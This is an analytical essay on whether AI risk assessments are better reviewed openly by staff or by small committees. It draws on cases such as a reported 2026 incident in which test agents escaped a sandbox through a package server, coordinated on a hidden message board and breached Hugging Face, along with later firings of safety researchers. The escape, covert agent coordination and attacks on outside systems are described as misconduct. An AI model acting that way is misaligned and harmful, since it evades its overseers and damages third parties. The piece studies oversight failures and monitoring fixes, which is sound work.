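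## What has happened inside technology and AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier. This is the closest public case to the sealed-test example, and both supporters of open review and defenders of committees can cite it.

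### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. It had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the internet. They could still download software packages from an internal server, as in the sealed-test example, and that server turned out to be the weak point. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with this chronology:

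| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI's staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
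| 5–7 July | The server had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led responders to the agents | They stopped the test and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced the incident |

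*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Although the agents escaped in July through a previously unknown flaw, OpenAI's responders knew by late June that agents were misusing this server to get around the network. That gave them reason to doubt that the environment was sealed, even without knowing the exact flaw. When the server failed a week later, the leaders of incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

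Supporters of open review can say that this is the problem they want to solve. Before OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, it could have shown its staff a short assessment that included the claim that the agents could reach neither the internet nor one another. Someone from the team that had seen otherwise in May could then have corrected the claim in two lines, and nobody would have needed to know in advance to ask that team. Waiting for comments would have delayed the restart, which came a day after the repairs, but six weeks had already passed since the problem was first seen.

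Employees may also have identified the underlying weakness. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, but it fits OpenAI's report, in which the company concedes that it had monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, not in research.

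If the account is right, it also shows the limits of adding readers. The two employees found a problem, raised it with the right people and were told that speed mattered more.

Defenders of committees have a stronger argument from the events of 27 June. The responders had seen what the agents were doing, and on-call staff still judged that the test could continue. OpenAI's explanation is that such behavior doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents, so recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. A security engineer could notice suspicious network traffic without understanding why cooperation between agents made the test unsafe. Hundreds of extra readers might have left the matter to the responders, as bystanders often do. A small group with expertise in both safety and security, and the power to stop the test, might have judged better.

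OpenAI's remedy follows this second line of argument. The company is centralizing its response to incidents, and plans to:

- define which model behaviors staff must escalate, and how severe each one is;
- make sure that someone sorts and passes on warnings, whether they come from software or from employees;
- specify which teams must take part in a response;
- settle who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

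This would give each warning a named owner. The plan covers who receives a warning and who decides, but not who else may read it. So a team that saw something odd in May would still depend on the owner to connect that observation with a test in July.

OpenAI also now uses software to monitor models' written reasoning and actions in much more of its research and to alert staff to problems. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The alert of 27 June was real, so this rule would have stopped that test. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it tested this on an incident it had already studied closely, and the next one may look different.

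The two arguments apply to different dates. On 27 June people had many of the relevant facts but judged them badly, and more readers might not have changed that. On 7 July the decision-makers lacked facts that their colleagues had, and a record open to all staff would have given those colleagues a chance to supply them. Acting in May would have been better still, because OpenAI kept training models while agents had access to the message board. Agents trained during that period built a new message board in July.

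The public record leaves out many facts that would help decide between the two sides, such as whom the team told in May and how many employees could read the responders' notes in June. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI but didn't examine how the company had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. The account of who knew what therefore comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

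According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic shares its Risk Reports with its staff, so sharing such reports evidently doesn't prevent every failure of this kind.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a letter published on 8 October, they warned that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", according to *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the news coverage.

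Each of them describes a different reason. In response to the complaint about his dealings with METR, Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Koch and two other critics of OpenAI report in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that the company told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations.

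OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the three researchers' personal phones. Constantin writes that the company found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research and one of the three outside investigators of the breach. Disappearing messages make it harder to establish afterwards what the researchers shared.

| Disputed point | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
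|---|---|---|
| Why it fired them | They worked closely with outside safety groups and put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | They showed a pattern of misconduct in handling sensitive information |
| Whether they shared secrets | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures |
| Whether the rules were clear | During the investigation of the breach, policies "were being developed in real time" | The policies were clear |
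| The effect on colleagues | People are now afraid to speak | The company has always encouraged staff to raise concerns |

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it means. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. That could be a trade secret, something an evaluator needs to judge whether a test system is sealed, or both. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them.

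The law may not help the researchers much. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, as saying that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't protect people who do that. By his account, an engineer who warns her own company about a package server has a better claim to protection than one who warns METR. But whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking or serious danger, and a disagreement about how to estimate a risk may involve neither.

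OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had sent a document about safety to three outside researchers for comment, after removing the sensitive parts. Balesni likewise says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that he kept his managers informed. Both times, the company denied that it was punishing anyone for raising concerns.

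Both disputes are mainly about contact with outsiders, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would punish someone for criticizing an assessment internally. The evidence that employees have become more guarded is also limited. It comes from three people with a grievance, though they had worked alongside those employees until a week before they wrote. OpenAI could test the claim by publishing how many concerns its staff raised each month before and after October.

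Open internal review could make such disputes more common, because it would give more employees information they might mishandle. A company that adopts it needs written rules on what staff may discuss with outside evaluators, and someone who can quickly approve borderline cases. It should also tell employees in writing which rule they broke. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, which makes it harder for him to contest the reason and for his colleagues to learn from it. Since November, embedded assessors have given some OpenAI staff an approved way to talk to outsiders.

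### Google's Dragonfly project

In 2018, the reviewers at Google couldn't find out what they were supposed to review. Google had been building Dragonfly, a search app for China that would block websites and searches censored by the Chinese government. The Intercept revealed the project that August, after someone who knew about it objected on moral grounds, and reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it.

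Google had teams that checked new products for privacy and security problems. The Intercept later reported that managers had shut members of these teams out of meetings about Dragonfly. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked on the privacy review before leaving the company, said that the head of Google's China business didn't think the reviewers should be able to question his decisions. Google described the project as exploratory and said it wasn't close to launching anything.

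About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter asking for more openness, so they could know what they were building. Privacy specialists also learned from the press that the Dragonfly team was using search records from a Chinese website that Google owned. They objected, and Google cut off the team's access to the data. According to The Intercept, this had effectively ended the project by December 2018. A Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had terminated it.

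The privacy specialists had the expertise and courage to object once they had the facts, so Dragonfly is good evidence that a project's managers can stop a small review team from doing its job by controlling what it learns. A rule that every project must appear on a list open to all staff would have made this much harder, even if most employees could see only a project's name and purpose.

This case is weaker evidence that employees in general would have improved the decision. Many who signed the letter objected to censorship itself, and Google's leaders already knew that the app would censor searches. Politicians and human rights groups were also pressing the company to stop, so it is unclear whether the employees' objections would have been enough to end the project if they had stayed inside Google.

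After employees forced Google to be more open about one project, the company gave them fewer regular chances to ask about others. In November 2019 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cut the weekly question-and-answer meetings for all staff to one a month and limited them to business and products. He gave repeated leaks from the meetings as one reason.

### From Facebook's open network to Meta's automated reviews

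In 2021, Facebook was unusually open internally. Researchers posted studies on an internal network about the harm its products might do, and employees from other parts of the company could read and discuss many of them. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left that spring, and The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them in September. One study had found that Instagram made body image worse for a substantial share of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies.

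Staff could raise concerns openly, but executives had no duty to answer them. The documents show staff describing problems and proposing changes, often without persuading the executives who made the decisions. Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children within weeks of the first news stories, although staff had been discussing some of the research for more than a year. Publicity seems to have led to the pause when internal discussion had not, but we can't tell from the documents how many other problems the company fixed quietly because someone had read a colleague's post.

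In October 2021 the New York Times reported that Facebook was restricting some internal discussion groups, including groups on safety and elections, to people whose work required access. The company told employees that leaks had led outsiders to misunderstand its work. Someone working on advertising software, for example, could no longer come across a study of election misinformation and notice that her system made the problem worse.

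The leak may have affected what employees wrote as well as what they could read. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that, within weeks of Haugen's disclosures, Facebook, by then renamed Meta, had changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children and harassment. Current and former employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers to involve a lawyer, so that their work might stay confidential in court, or to describe their findings more vaguely. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. If the employees are right, the leak led Meta to make its research less useful even to the people who could still read it.

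NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of new features for risks to privacy and society. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes before launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, along with a list of requirements to meet. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. But internal documents that NPR saw showed the company was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas too, including AI safety and risks to young people.

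In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization, saying that automation had made reviews more consistent. These reviews are broader than the frontier model assessments that Meta's AI safety framework requires, so the cuts don't show that software now approves frontier models.

An automated reviewer, like the committee in the sealed-test example, depends on what the product team writes down, and a team that doesn't know about a package server won't mention one. The company could easily combine automation with open reading by letting all its staff search the completed questionnaires and having people review again any decision that an employee questions.

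### Closed compartments at OpenAI

OpenAI has restricted internal access mainly to stop rivals from copying its technology. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply limited which employees could learn about new algorithms and products, a practice known as "tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company tightened its security further after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI said DeepSeek might have improperly used outputs from OpenAI's models to build it.

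One person told the newspaper that staff at first had access to everything or nothing, and that the company later got better at giving people only what they needed. This works well if someone knows who needs what. The engineer with the package server needs to know about a hacking test only because of a connection nobody has noticed, so a need-to-know rule would leave her out.

There is no public evidence that compartments were to blame for the events of summer 2026. The model most responsible for the breach was an internal research prototype, and the people who saw the early signs weren't the ones who restarted the tests. Those facts are consistent with that explanation, but busy teams also lose information at companies that have no secrecy rules.

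### What leaks cost

The danger these companies were guarding against is real. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. He copied hundreds of files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work. The hacker took details from the discussions but, according to the New York Times, didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models. A forum where employees comment on risk assessments would be an obvious target for the same kind of attack.

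Ding took chip and software designs, though, which a risk assessment can usually leave out. Haugen's documents embarrassed Facebook but gave nobody a way to hurt people. A company tends to treat all of these as leaks and respond by restricting access. For everyone else, a stolen chip design, instructions that help with a biological weapon and an embarrassing study are very different, and the public may benefit from seeing the study. A company therefore has more reason than the public to want assessments kept from its staff.

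A rough calculation shows how these drawbacks affect the trade-off. Suppose that in the same company of 3,000, one employee knows about a flaw, and each person with access to the assessment has a 1 in 10 chance of reading it and a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it.

| Who gets access | Chance of a leak | Chance that the right person reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 employees chosen at random | 2% | 0.7% |
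| All 3,000 employees | 26% | 10% |
| The same 200, plus the right person, whom the company asks by name | 2% | Close to 100% |

Opening the assessment to everyone raises the chance of a leak by 24 percentage points and the chance that the right person reads the assessment by 9. This is worthwhile only if missing the flaw would do more than about two and a half times as much harm as a leak. That could easily be true if the flaw lets a model escape and the leak is merely embarrassing, but probably not if the document explains how to make a weapon, because nobody can take back that information once it leaks.

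Asking the right person by name is far better on both counts, but it works only if the author knows the assessment depends on that person. A company could get some of the same benefit by giving everyone a short version of the assessment that includes the claims about its own systems but leaves out dangerous details. Anyone who thinks a claim is wrong could ask to see more. A manager can easily describe an embarrassing fact as a dangerous one, so someone outside the project should check what the short version leaves out.

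### Which failures become public

The public usually hears about leaks to the press, but it may never hear about a flaw that a closed committee missed unless an employee talks, an outsider notices the damage, or an investigator uncovers it. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and Nolan writes that it disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to misaligned activity by its agents. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own servers in July, the public might never have learned what the team saw in May.

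This makes openness look worse than it is when people compare well-known cases. Other omissions make it look better than it is. If 3,000 employees can read an assessment and none of them do, open review has failed, but the failure makes no news. Thefts can also stay hidden. OpenAI's executives told their staff about the 2023 intrusion soon after it happened, but the public learned of it more than a year later.

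Successes are even harder to see. When an engineer corrects an assessment before a test, or a committee quietly cancels a test, reporters have nothing to find. The famous cases can therefore show how a review fails, but not how often open reviews or small committees fail.

Official investigations may reveal cases that nobody chose to publicize. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 in an inquiry into its security incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Investigators can demand internal messages that show who raised a concern and who dismissed it. But they usually investigate companies after something has gone wrong, so their files will contain few of the warnings that worked.
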